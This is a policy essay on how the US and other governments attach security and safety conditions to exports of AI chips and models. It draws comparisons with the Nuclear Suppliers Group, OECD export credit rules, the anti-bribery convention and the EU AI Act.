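The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), lists several kinds of financial help, including direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. These help the exporter make a sale, but part of the benefit can reach the buyer. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on a $1 billion data-centre loan from 9 to 7 percent, the buyer would save about $20 million in the first year. It could accept security terms that cost $15 million a year and still be better off, unless a rival's government offered an equally cheap loan without those terms.

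To qualify, companies form a consortium and propose a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, AI models, security measures, and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires the lead company to be American. The Commerce Department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from the United States. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a category that includes China, and the ban extends to Chinese open-weight models even if an American company runs them. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country.

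The security terms are much looser. The lead company must describe the privacy and security measures in its package and say which American cybersecurity standards they meet, or which comparable standards suit the target market. Officials consider cybersecurity and the likely users and uses when they decide whether the package is in the national interest. The call sets no minimum level of security and does not require tests of the models for dangerous abilities. A customer can also buy some layers without the others, so the call does not require anyone to take the security layer.

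The administration's AI Action Plan had set a firmer goal, quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, of supporting deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had also urged the Commerce Department to specify baseline measures for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to a lot of computing power. It suggested customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and protection against chip smuggling, and argued that companies would also benefit, because packages that already met these standards would be less exposed to later changes in export controls. So far, the government has offered to pay for security without specifying how much security it expects in return.

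### Results since the June deadline

Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that this was three times what officials had expected, and that they worried about having too few staff to carry out the work. On 16 November the Commerce Department selected 33 consortia. These are led by 19 companies, some of which lead several, and the leaders include Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

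American diplomats will now offer these packages to foreign buyers from what the government calls a "menu". The consortia get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*), but no guaranteed licence, loan or contract. The list therefore shows that exporters want the support, but not yet that any buyer has accepted a condition because of it.

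A second track, for companies pursuing a specific foreign deal, opened for applications on 30 November. Applicants need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This track could tie payment to conditions more closely, because officials would know who the buyer was and could ask for protections at a particular site.

### Paying for deals that would have happened anyway

Just Security's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published before the June deadline, warned that the programme might mostly take credit for sales that American companies would have made anyway. The first project marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already buys from American suppliers. Applicants to the call say what federal help they want, but judge for themselves whether they need it. The article recommends that companies identify the specific obstacle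 to a deal and explain how federal support would remove it. It acknowledges a drawback of this stricter test, which is that a deal that cannot go ahead without public money is more likely to be a bad investment.

This criticism matters less for safety conditions than for exports. A loan to a Korean data centre may not increase American sales, but it could still pay for better protection of model weights if the loan required it. The article itself proposes making support conditional on customer verification, cybersecurity and anti-smuggling measures. The current programme's weakness is that it ties payment only loosely to protection.

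The amount of money available also limits what Washington can ask for. IFP estimated that the two agencies most likely to finance the programme have about $305 billion to commit over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year, for everything they support, including roads and power stations. It expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. One of the agencies, the Export-Import Bank, had also signalled that it might spend all of its remaining $100 billion on energy and minerals. A company like Microsoft is unlikely to accept much inconvenience for a share of whatever financing is left. A loan guarantee could matter far more to a buyer in a poorer country that struggles to borrow.

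Support from Washington can even make an American offer less attractive. Many governments want American technology without looking dependent on the United States, and official backing makes that harder. Just Security cites France, which hosted its national health data on Microsoft's cloud. After years of controversy over whether the US government could access the data, France moved to a domestic supplier.

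### Permission as payment

For buyers in the Gulf, permission to buy chips is worth more than a cheap loan. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centres that American companies operate there. In return, Qatar must meet requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor its compliance.

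Qatar accepted these terms four months after Washington exempted selected buyers in the UAE from licensing, so the exemption is not yet the regional standard. The published description is too short to show how strict the terms are, but they apply to a very large order that Huawei could not have filled. American operators will also keep two-thirds of the chips, and they can cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

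Granting permission in return for conditions costs the US Treasury nothing, because Washington is only relaxing its own restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did the same with H200 sales to China by giving exporters that meet its conditions a better chance of a licence. But this incentive works only while the buyer can't get similar chips elsewhere and Washington doesn't give others the same permission without conditions. If more governments receive exemptions like the UAE's, Qatar will have less reason to keep up customer checks in return for its chips.

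### Buyers who want the checks

Some customers would ask for safeguards even if no supplier required them. A hospital that uses AI to read scans has to answer to patients and regulators if the system fails. Insurers are another source of pressure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers were asking American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company that can show an insurer an independent audit may be able to get cover that its competitors cannot, and would then see the audit as part of what it is buying.

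Governments may want to check AI models themselves. IFP proposes that American export packages include "sovereign evaluations toolkits", hardware and software that let a country test a model's performance and its compliance with local rules. The tests would make a doubtful government more willing to buy, so the supplier would have a commercial reason to include the toolkits.

IFP also recommends confidential computing, a feature of some chips that protects data even while the processor is working on it. A ministry could then use an American company's data centre with less fear that the company, or the US government, would read its files. But this protection can conflict with other conditions. Microsoft had trouble finding out what Israel's Unit 8200 was doing on its cloud because it had promised not to look at customers' content. If confidential computing had also prevented it from looking,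 Microsoft would have found a use restriction even harder to enforce.

Buyers mostly want conditions that protect themselves and the people they answer to. An interior ministry that plans to track dissidents may pay to keep hackers out of its data centre, but it has no reason to ask for a limit on surveillance.

### Why the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank adopted safeguards

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) approved an environmental and social framework in February 2016, a month after it opened, although it could have competed with the World Bank by asking less of its borrowers. Borrowers have to assess the harm a project might do, plan for people who would lose their homes or land, and consult Indigenous peoples it would affect. Complying takes time and money, and a government in a hurry to build a dam would probably prefer a lender that didn't require these steps.

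Much of the pressure for safeguards came from the countries that China wanted as members. Britain, Germany, France and Italy decided to join in 2015, even though American officials had publicly questioned whether the bank would meet international standards. In *The evolution of China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, Jeffrey Wilson (2019) argues that China first saw the bank as a way to challenge the existing order and later as a way to gain status within it. To attract Western members, China accepted rules much like those of the older banks.

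The AIIB also needed partners and investors. It financed most of its first projects jointly with lenders such as the World Bank, and these projects often followed the partner's safeguards. Without comparable rules, the AIIB would have been harder to work with. It raises much of its money by selling bonds, and some buyers would probably have been reluctant to finance a lender whose projects were known for evicting villagers.

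The new bank's safeguards survived because its members, partners and investors wanted them, although borrowers had to carry them out. The bank has generally not demanded the economic reforms that the World Bank attaches to its policy loans. It seems to have kept the conditions that its backers cared about and left out most of the others. An AI supplier could be in a similar position if its shareholders or the banks that finance its data centres insisted on security audits.

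Academic comparisons have generally found the AIIB's written rules close to those of older development banks, but with more room for discretion. The bank can rely on a borrower's own laws and procedures if it considers them adequate. Campaign groups also complained that the first version of the rules set no firm deadlines for publishing environmental assessments before the board voted on a project. How strictly the bank applies its rules is harder to judge, partly because many early projects used another lender's rules. The AIIB is therefore better evidence that a new competitor will adopt safeguards than that it will enforce them.

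### When the buyer's government makes the rule

A law in the buyer's country can require the same safeguard of every supplier, so the buyer can't avoid it by switching. In the earlier example, a buyer gained 30 from one supplier's chips and 20 from a rival's, so it would have refused an audit from the first supplier that reduced its gain by 12. If the buyer's own government requires that audit for either supplier's chips, the gains fall to 18 and 8, and the buyer still prefers the first supplier by 10.

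David Vogel described how such rules spread in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to avoid losing one of their largest markets. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere, and the national standard later moved towards California's. Political scientists call this the California effect. Trade with a large, strict market raises standards instead of causing a race to the bottom.

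Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in a 2012 article and in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies often follow EU rules worldwide even when no other government makes them do so. Bradford gives five conditions for this:

- The market is large enough that companies will not abandon it.
- Its government is able to write and enforce detailed rules.
- Its government wants strict rules.
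- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies find it cheaper or easier to meet one standard everywhere than to make separate versions.

The last of these is the least certain for AI. Suppose a developer can meet EU rules worldwide for 30, or meet them only for European customers for 10 plus another 25 to maintain a separate European version. The developer will follow the rules everywhere, because 30 is less than 35. If the cost of a separate version falls to 15, the Europe-only total falls to 25, and the developer will give customers outside Europe the unregulated version.

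Developers can limit some safeguards to particular countries much more easily than other safeguards. Testing a model before release benefits every customer, since the same trained model usually serves all of them. But a developer can turn on a hosted model's filter in France and leave it off in another country. Developers can also withhold a model from Europeans. Meta did this in 2024, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Its licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that process images gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU.

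### The EU AI Act and foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025 these developers have had to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Most developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models are among the most powerful.

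The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply even if the model is open-weight. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

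These duties cover much of what American export rules leave out, such as tests for dangerous abilities. They apply to Chinese and American developers alike, so a European customer cannot legally avoid them by choosing a Chinese model. Enforcement will probably be less consistent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting the duties in 2025, while Meta refused and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A developer that gives its model away and has no staff or revenue in Europe has little to lose from a fine.

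Competition can also weaken a buyer's rule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Technical standards were late, but European leaders also feared that regulation was holding back Europe's AI companies.

The larger limit is that the importing country has to make the rule. The EU can protect Europeans because it controls access to a rich market. A government that wants AI for repression will not pass a law against that use, and the AI Act does not cover systems for purely military or national security purposes. Importing countries' rules can replace a supplier's conditions on testing and documentation in some countries, but they cannot replace a use restriction aimed at the buyer's government.

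### Checks inside the chip

A supplier can also reduce the burden of a condition by building the check into the product. A chip that reports its own location could spare a data centre some inspections and paperwork, and would help enforce a promise not to resell it.

The usual method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip in the Malaysian state of Johor replies to a server in nearby Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

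Network congestion can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. A smuggler could leave a computer in Johor to respond in place of a chip in China, but that computer would need the chip's secret key. The smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. It would then stop responding, which would give the authorities a reason to ask where it is but would not reveal its location.

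A location check would help enforce a ban on smuggling, but a data centre in Johor that rents its chips to a Chinese company would pass the check, because the chips are where they should be. The remote-access rule of November 2026 would therefore still depend on data centres knowing their customers.

Members of Congress from both parties backed the Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate and the House in May 2025, to make location checks compulsory. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require them on the advanced chips that export controls cover. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or been tampered with. The department would later study whether to require further security features.

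Critics object that such features will drive customers to suppliers whose products lack them. An honest data-centre owner pays almost nothing to run a location check, but may fear that a later update will turn it into an off switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and argued that a kill switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

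China's reaction supports the objection only weakly, because the accusation suited Beijing's existing policy of replacing American chips. A buyer in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, with no chip industry to protect, might care much less about a location check. But fear of an off switch could still help Huawei win customers who distrust Washington.

Nvidia's location software, announced in December 2025, partly answers this fear. Customers choose whether to install it, and Nvidia said it would publish the code that runs on their machines so that they could see what it does. The software also monitors power use and faults across a data centre, which gives operators a reason to want it. But a smuggler will not install it. Making the location check compulsory would close that gap but remove the choice that makes the software easy for wary customers to accept.

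## Agreements among suppliers not to undercut one another

If every supplier had to build the same location check into its chips, a buyer could not avoid the check by switching to a rival. Governments have agreed to common rules of this kind on nuclear technology, export loans and bribery, whereas the argument that competition removes conditions depends on suppliers being unable to make such agreements.

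### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Suppliers of nuclear technology were competing hard, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with reactors, a package that the US government would not let American companies offer.

Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common terms, according to the group's own history, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). They were Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was the United States' main rival, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has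 48 members.

In 1978 the Nuclear Suppliers Group published guidelines with a "trigger list" of reactors, fuel, enrichment plants and other items made specially for nuclear use. Selling any of these items triggers a requirement that the buyer accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting for nuclear material. The buyer's government also promises not to pass on the most sensitive items without the seller's consent. A buyer therefore can't avoid inspections by ordering from another member.

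The original guidelines did not require inspections of everything nuclear in the buyer's country, and they did not cover dual-use goods, such as machine tools, that also have ordinary industrial uses. While the group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, Iraq bought dual-use goods for a secret weapons programme. In 1992 the members agreed to make significant new exports to a country without nuclear weapons only if all of its nuclear activities were under safeguards. They also agreed to control dual-use goods.

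For those goods they adopted a no-undercut rule. Suppose Japan refuses to sell a machine tool because it fears the buyer will use it to make weapons. Japan sends the other members a denial notice, and a member that receives a similar order has to consult Japan before approving it. That member may still approve the sale, because the group doesn't decide on licences collectively, but the buyer can't hide the refusal. The group's current guidelines, published by the IAEA, also call for particular restraint in selling sensitive nuclear technology to a country if several members have issued denial notices against buyers there.

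The safeguards condition put pressure on India, which would not open its weapons programme to inspectors. By 2008 a shortage of uranium was holding back its power reactors. That September the group made an exception and allowed members to supply India's inspected civilian sites. In return India promised to separate those sites from its military ones, accept the Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

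The United States, which had helped to found the group, pushed for the exception. It wanted India as a partner against China and hoped for reactor orders. French and Russian companies wanted Indian orders too. But the suppliers changed the rule together instead of undercutting one another, so the exception looks more like a strategic waiver than a result of competition.

China joined the group in 2004 and went on to build more reactors for Pakistan. Those reactors are under safeguards, but Pakistan does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. China argued that an agreement from before it joined covered the sales. Other members disputed this but could not stop the sales, because the guidelines are not legally binding and the group decides by consensus. China made an exception for an ally despite its membership, much as the United States had done for India.

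### The right to match a rival's loan

Governments often lend money to foreign buyers of their country's exports, or guarantee bank loans to them. A cheap loan can win a contract for a worse product. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, rich countries competed to offer better terms, which became expensive for all of them. In 1978 they agreed on limits through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

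The OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) is a "Gentlemen's Agreement" with 11 participants, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It sets minimum interest rates and minimum fees for the risk that a borrower will not repay. The buyer must pay at least 15 percent of the contract's value up front, and most loans are limited to 15 years. The agreement does not cover military equipment or farm products.

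A participant must tell the others at least ten days before it commits to certain large loans, including those that run for more than ten years. The others may then offer the same terms. If a participant suspects that another's offer is too generous, it can ask for an explanation, which the other must give within two working days, and then for a meeting. The disputed terms can't take effect until the meeting is over.

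The right to match makes undercutting pointless unless it is secret. Suppose two countries' companies are equally likely to win a contract worth 20, so each country can expect 10 on average. One government could offer a cheaper loan, which costs it 5 if its company wins. If the rival government doesn't find out, the first government's company is certain to win, and its country gains 15. If the rival matches the loan, the companies are again equally likely to win, but the winner's country gains only 15. Each country can then expect 7.5 on average, instead of the 10 it could expect without the cheaper loans.

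*Power Transitions and Global Trade Governance* (Hopewell, 2019) draws on interviews with more than 45 negotiators and officials, who described violations by participants as extremely rare. This evidence is partly self-reported, but other researchers cited in the article also found high compliance.

### What Chinese lending did to the export credit rules

China never joined the OECD agreement on export credit. By 2014 it was providing $58 billion a year in export credit, more than all the G7 countries combined. It did not have to announce its loans in advance, so its competitors often learned the terms only through leaks. In one $500 million sale of locomotives to Pakistan, China's export bank charged a risk fee of 8 percent, when the OECD rules would have required about 21 percent. If the loan covered the full price, the difference was worth about $65 million.

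Participants may match an outsider's terms, but they must first make a reasonable effort to verify them. An official at one export credit agency told Hopewell that if China breaks the terms, "we won't even know it's happening". Leaked cases may also give a distorted picture because, according to Hopewell, China's usual interest rates are thought to be close to the OECD's, with cheaper loans for strategically important contracts.

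Hopewell concluded that Chinese lending was eroding the agreement. More recent figures in the US Export-Import Bank's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition* suggest that the agreement has survived better than participants feared.

| Medium- and long-term export credit, $ billion | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the OECD rules | 58.9 | 55.8 | 98.5 |
| Outside the OECD rules | 50.6 | 15.3 | 24.1 |
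| Share under the OECD rules | 54% | 78% | 80% |

China's export banks reduced their lending after 2018 for their own reasons, so the recovery is not evidence that the rules restrained China. Chinese state-owned companies now finance more projects directly, and these figures exclude that money. China's export banks did not answer EXIM's request for data, so their total of about $23.5 billion is an estimate. Lending under the rules rose in 2025 mainly because of Italian loans for cruise ships and a large French nuclear project.

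The participants have also loosened their terms. When Hopewell wrote, most loans had to be repaid within 8.5 or 10 years, while Chinese loans usually ran for 12 to 15. In 2023 the participants raised the limit to 15 years for most projects and up to 22 years for some climate-friendly ones, according to the Berne Union's *Landmark modernisation for OECD Arrangement on export credits*. The new general limit matches the longest usual Chinese term.

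A second round of changes is under discussion. The Council of the European Union's *Report on developments in the EU's export finance system* (2026) lists flexibility that would help exporters compete with lenders outside the OECD as one aim of the changes. The G7's export credit agencies have agreed to work together on the revision, according to EXIM. The participants are changing their terms jointly and still have a common limit, so this is not a race to the bottom. But pressure from an outsider can evidently weaken an agreement even if every member obeys it.

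Members can also avoid the rules by using types of finance the rules don't cover. ODI's *Levelling the playing field* describes this as a growing problem. EXIM reports that more countries are offering loans that don't require the borrower to buy their exports, though the volume of such loans was lower in 2025 ($17 billion) than in 2016 ($19.5 billion).

The participants made one rule stricter over the same period, agreeing in October 2021 to stop financing new coal-fired power stations that do not capture their carbon emissions. This rule resembles a safety condition because most of the benefit goes to people outside the sale. According to Hopewell's *Negotiating in the Dragon's Shadow*, the United States had led earlier negotiations on coal within the OECD group, without China. A month before the 2021 agreement, Xi Jinping announced that China would build no new coal power stations abroad,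 so the participants could give up this business with less fear that China would take it. The EU later proposed similar limits on oil and gas, but the participants could not agree.

### The ban on foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Their foreign competitors faced no such ban, and some European countries let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. American companies complained that they were losing contracts. Congress responded in 1988 by keeping the law and asking the president to seek an international agreement.

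The result was the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which governments signed in 1997. The more than 40 countries that now belong to it must make foreign bribery a crime, and they review one another's laws and enforcement. The United States also prosecutes foreign companies that fall under its jurisdiction, for instance because they list shares in New York. The German company Siemens paid American authorities about $800 million in 2008. An American rule that had burdened only American companies thus came to bind many of their rivals.

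But enforcement has been uneven. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International put only the United States and Switzerland in its top category for enforcement. China and India never joined the convention.

Chapman, Jensen, Malesky and Wolford (2021), in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, asked whether the convention had increased bribery. If companies from member states stop paying bribes, an official has fewer companies to collect from, and a company from a non-member state has a better chance of winning a contract with a bribe. Their model and their data on foreign companies in Vietnam suggest that companies from non-member states did bribe more as enforcement tightened. If so, the fall in bribery among members' companies overstates what the convention achieved. But the evidence comes from surveys about an illegal act in one country, so the size of the effect elsewhere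 is uncertain.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new investigations under the 1977 act for 180 days, arguing that enforcement made American companies less competitive. The department resumed in June under narrower guidelines, which include whether American companies lost business because others paid bribes as a factor. The order was hard to reconcile with the convention, which bars prosecutors from considering the national economic interest.

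A government can therefore cite competition as a reason to relax a rule that most of its main competitors also have. Other members did not visibly follow, and Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption task force in March 2025.

### Chips, hosted models and open weights

These agreements worked best when a few suppliers controlled the market, could see one another's sales, and could respond to cheating. It also helped if the suppliers themselves suffered when the rule failed. Nuclear weapons threaten the countries that sell reactors, and a subsidy war drains the budgets of the governments that fight it. Bribery mostly harms people in the buyer's country, which may be one reason so few governments enforce the ban vigorously.

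| | Chips | Hosted models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes, for the best chips | Few leading developers, many cloud hosts | No, any capable developer can publish |
| Visible sales | Large data centres, but not resale | Rarely, because terms are often secret | Yes, but only after release |
| Harm to suppliers | Mainly from diversion | Mainly from hacking and theft | Mainly from hacking and biological misuse |
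| Response to cheating | Withhold chips or the machines that make them | Withdraw a model from a cheating host | Almost none |

Chips are the closest parallel to the nuclear case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. A chip supplier that cheated on the agreement could lose access to Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory. This threat is much weaker against China, because the United States and its allies already withhold the best machines and memory, but they could offer to relax those controls if China joined.

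The main difficulty with hosted models is that suppliers don't see one another's terms. Denial notices could help. If Microsoft had notified other cloud companies when it cut off Unit 8200, a no-undercut rule would have required Amazon to consult Microsoft before taking the unit's data. But the unit had begun moving its data before Microsoft acted, so the notice might have come too late. Competing companies that agree to refuse a customer may also break competition law, so a government would probably have to set up the system.

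Such agreements work poorly for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse a release. If one developer breaks the agreement, every buyer can get the model, whereas a country that undercuts the others on a reactor supplies only one buyer. An agreement would therefore have to cover what developers do before they publish the weights, for example by requiring them to test for dangerous abilities and delay release if the model fails.

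A right to match is also riskier for safety conditions than for loans. Governments that match each other's cheap loans mostly waste their own money, while an AI supplier that removes a safeguard to match a rival exposes other people to harm. A supplier that cares about the safeguard may not want to carry out its threat to match, and its rivals would know this. The nuclear system of common conditions and denial notices is therefore a better model, even though it has no strong penalty.

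Suppliers also have to worry enough about the harm. Governments could plausibly agree on protecting model weights, or on safeguards against biological weapons, because a failure could hurt any of them. They have much less reason to agree on a ban on AI surveillance, which mainly protects the buyer's own citizens.

### Proposals for AI suppliers

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI developers, and an international agency would set common safeguards and check compliance. Members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country could regain access by meeting the standards.

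Under the agreement, governments would first give each chip an identity number and record transfers in a registry. Belfield suggests the registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Audits and on-chip security features would come next. Members would refuse sales to countries outside the agreement only once these were in place. Chips become outdated quickly, so a country could not simply stockpile them before breaking the rules.

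Belfield argues that members would want to prevent "compute havens", places where developers could avoid regulation much as companies use tax havens. This gives countries with strict rules a good reason to cooperate, but they would have to apply those rules to friendly countries too. Belfield names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent losing access. In July 2026, however, the United States removed the licence requirement for the UAE's armed forces. An agreement that allowed such waivers would probably face the same problem that the Nuclear Suppliers Group faced over India and Pakistan.

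The proposal also assumes that developers will keep needing huge numbers of chips for the most advanced models. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the proposal. The agreement would also do little about a model that a compliant developer trained and then published.

Chips for Peace, which Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024, adds a reward for cooperating. Members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with one another and with other countries that followed the rules, and act together to stop non-members from undercutting them. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered nuclear technology for civilian use. Like the loans and chip permissions described earlier, the shared benefits would make membership more attractive to buyers. They would also make it harder to expel a member that broke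 the rules, since the others would lose a customer or partner.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification in 2023. An international body would certify whole countries, rather than individual companies or models, if their AI regulation met a common standard. Members could then ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting chips and other inputs to them. The import ban is the proposal's main advantage because it lets members pressure a country that makes its own chips. China, for example, could do without Nvidia's chips more easily than without European and American customers.

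However, to enforce an import ban, members would have to know which products involved uncertified AI. A customs officer can't see whether an engineer used a Chinese model to design a pump. Members might have to ban all of a country's goods in the affected industries, which would be very expensive for them too.

Unlike these proposals, Pax Silica already exists. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 as a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the UAE and India followed in early 2026. The signatories promised to reduce risky dependencies and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern.

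The declaration is not binding and contains no common licence conditions, denial notices or duty to consult before supplying a buyer that another member has refused. Its main purpose is to strengthen a group of trusted suppliers and customers against China. Its members include several of the countries that an agreement on chips would need, but they have not yet agreed to keep any safety condition.

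### Could an agreement work without China?

Belfield thinks an agency including every country with advanced AI would better prevent undercutting on safety, but expects one made up of American allies. Mutual hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls and fear of espionage make Chinese membership unlikely. An allied agreement could work for now on large orders of advanced chips, because Huawei can't fill them. Export credit gives some idea of how long this might last. China and the other large emerging economies provided less than 3 percent of the world's official export finance in 2000 and 40 percent in 2014.

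Some undercutting happens among American companies and doesn't involve China. Google and Amazon reportedly won Israel's Nimbus contract by accepting terms that Microsoft had resisted. Washington could forbid American cloud companies to sign away their right to suspend a customer, which would bind all three without a treaty. A buyer could still turn to a foreign company, but would have fewer good options.

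Open models are the hardest case because the leading ones are Chinese. A rule that covered only American and allied developers would remove the weaker open models and leave the strongest. But China might not have to join a formal agreement. Its pledge on coal power stations made it easier for others to adopt a similar rule, and a Chinese decision to test models before publishing them could have the same effect. Beijing has its own reason to do this, since criminals can use an open model against Chinese banks as easily as against Korean ones.

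### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that it is supposed to cover the technology's risks and benefits.

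The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to handle AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

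Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement.

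None of these reported commitments covers exports. The two governments did not agree on conditions for selling chips or models, on tests before a developer publishes weights, or on telling each other when they refuse a buyer. The military commitment covers each country's own use of AI and, as reported, does not require either country to impose the same limit on its customers. The United States also kept tightening its export rules, and its restrictions on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit.

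The incident channel could still become useful for exports. If an attacker used a Chinese open model against an American hospital, for example, Washington could use the channel to report the attack and ask for changes to the next release. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's denial notices also rely on governments sharing information they would normally keep to themselves.

China and the United States have tried to write common rules for exporters before. In 2012 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, then vice-president, started talks on export credit rules that would include China. In November 2020 the EU and ten other governments suspended the technical negotiations because, according to the Council of the European Union, the participants could not agree on disclosing their loan terms or on standards for sustainable debt. The EU considered calling a new high-level meeting in 2025 but decided that the conditions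 for one had not been met.
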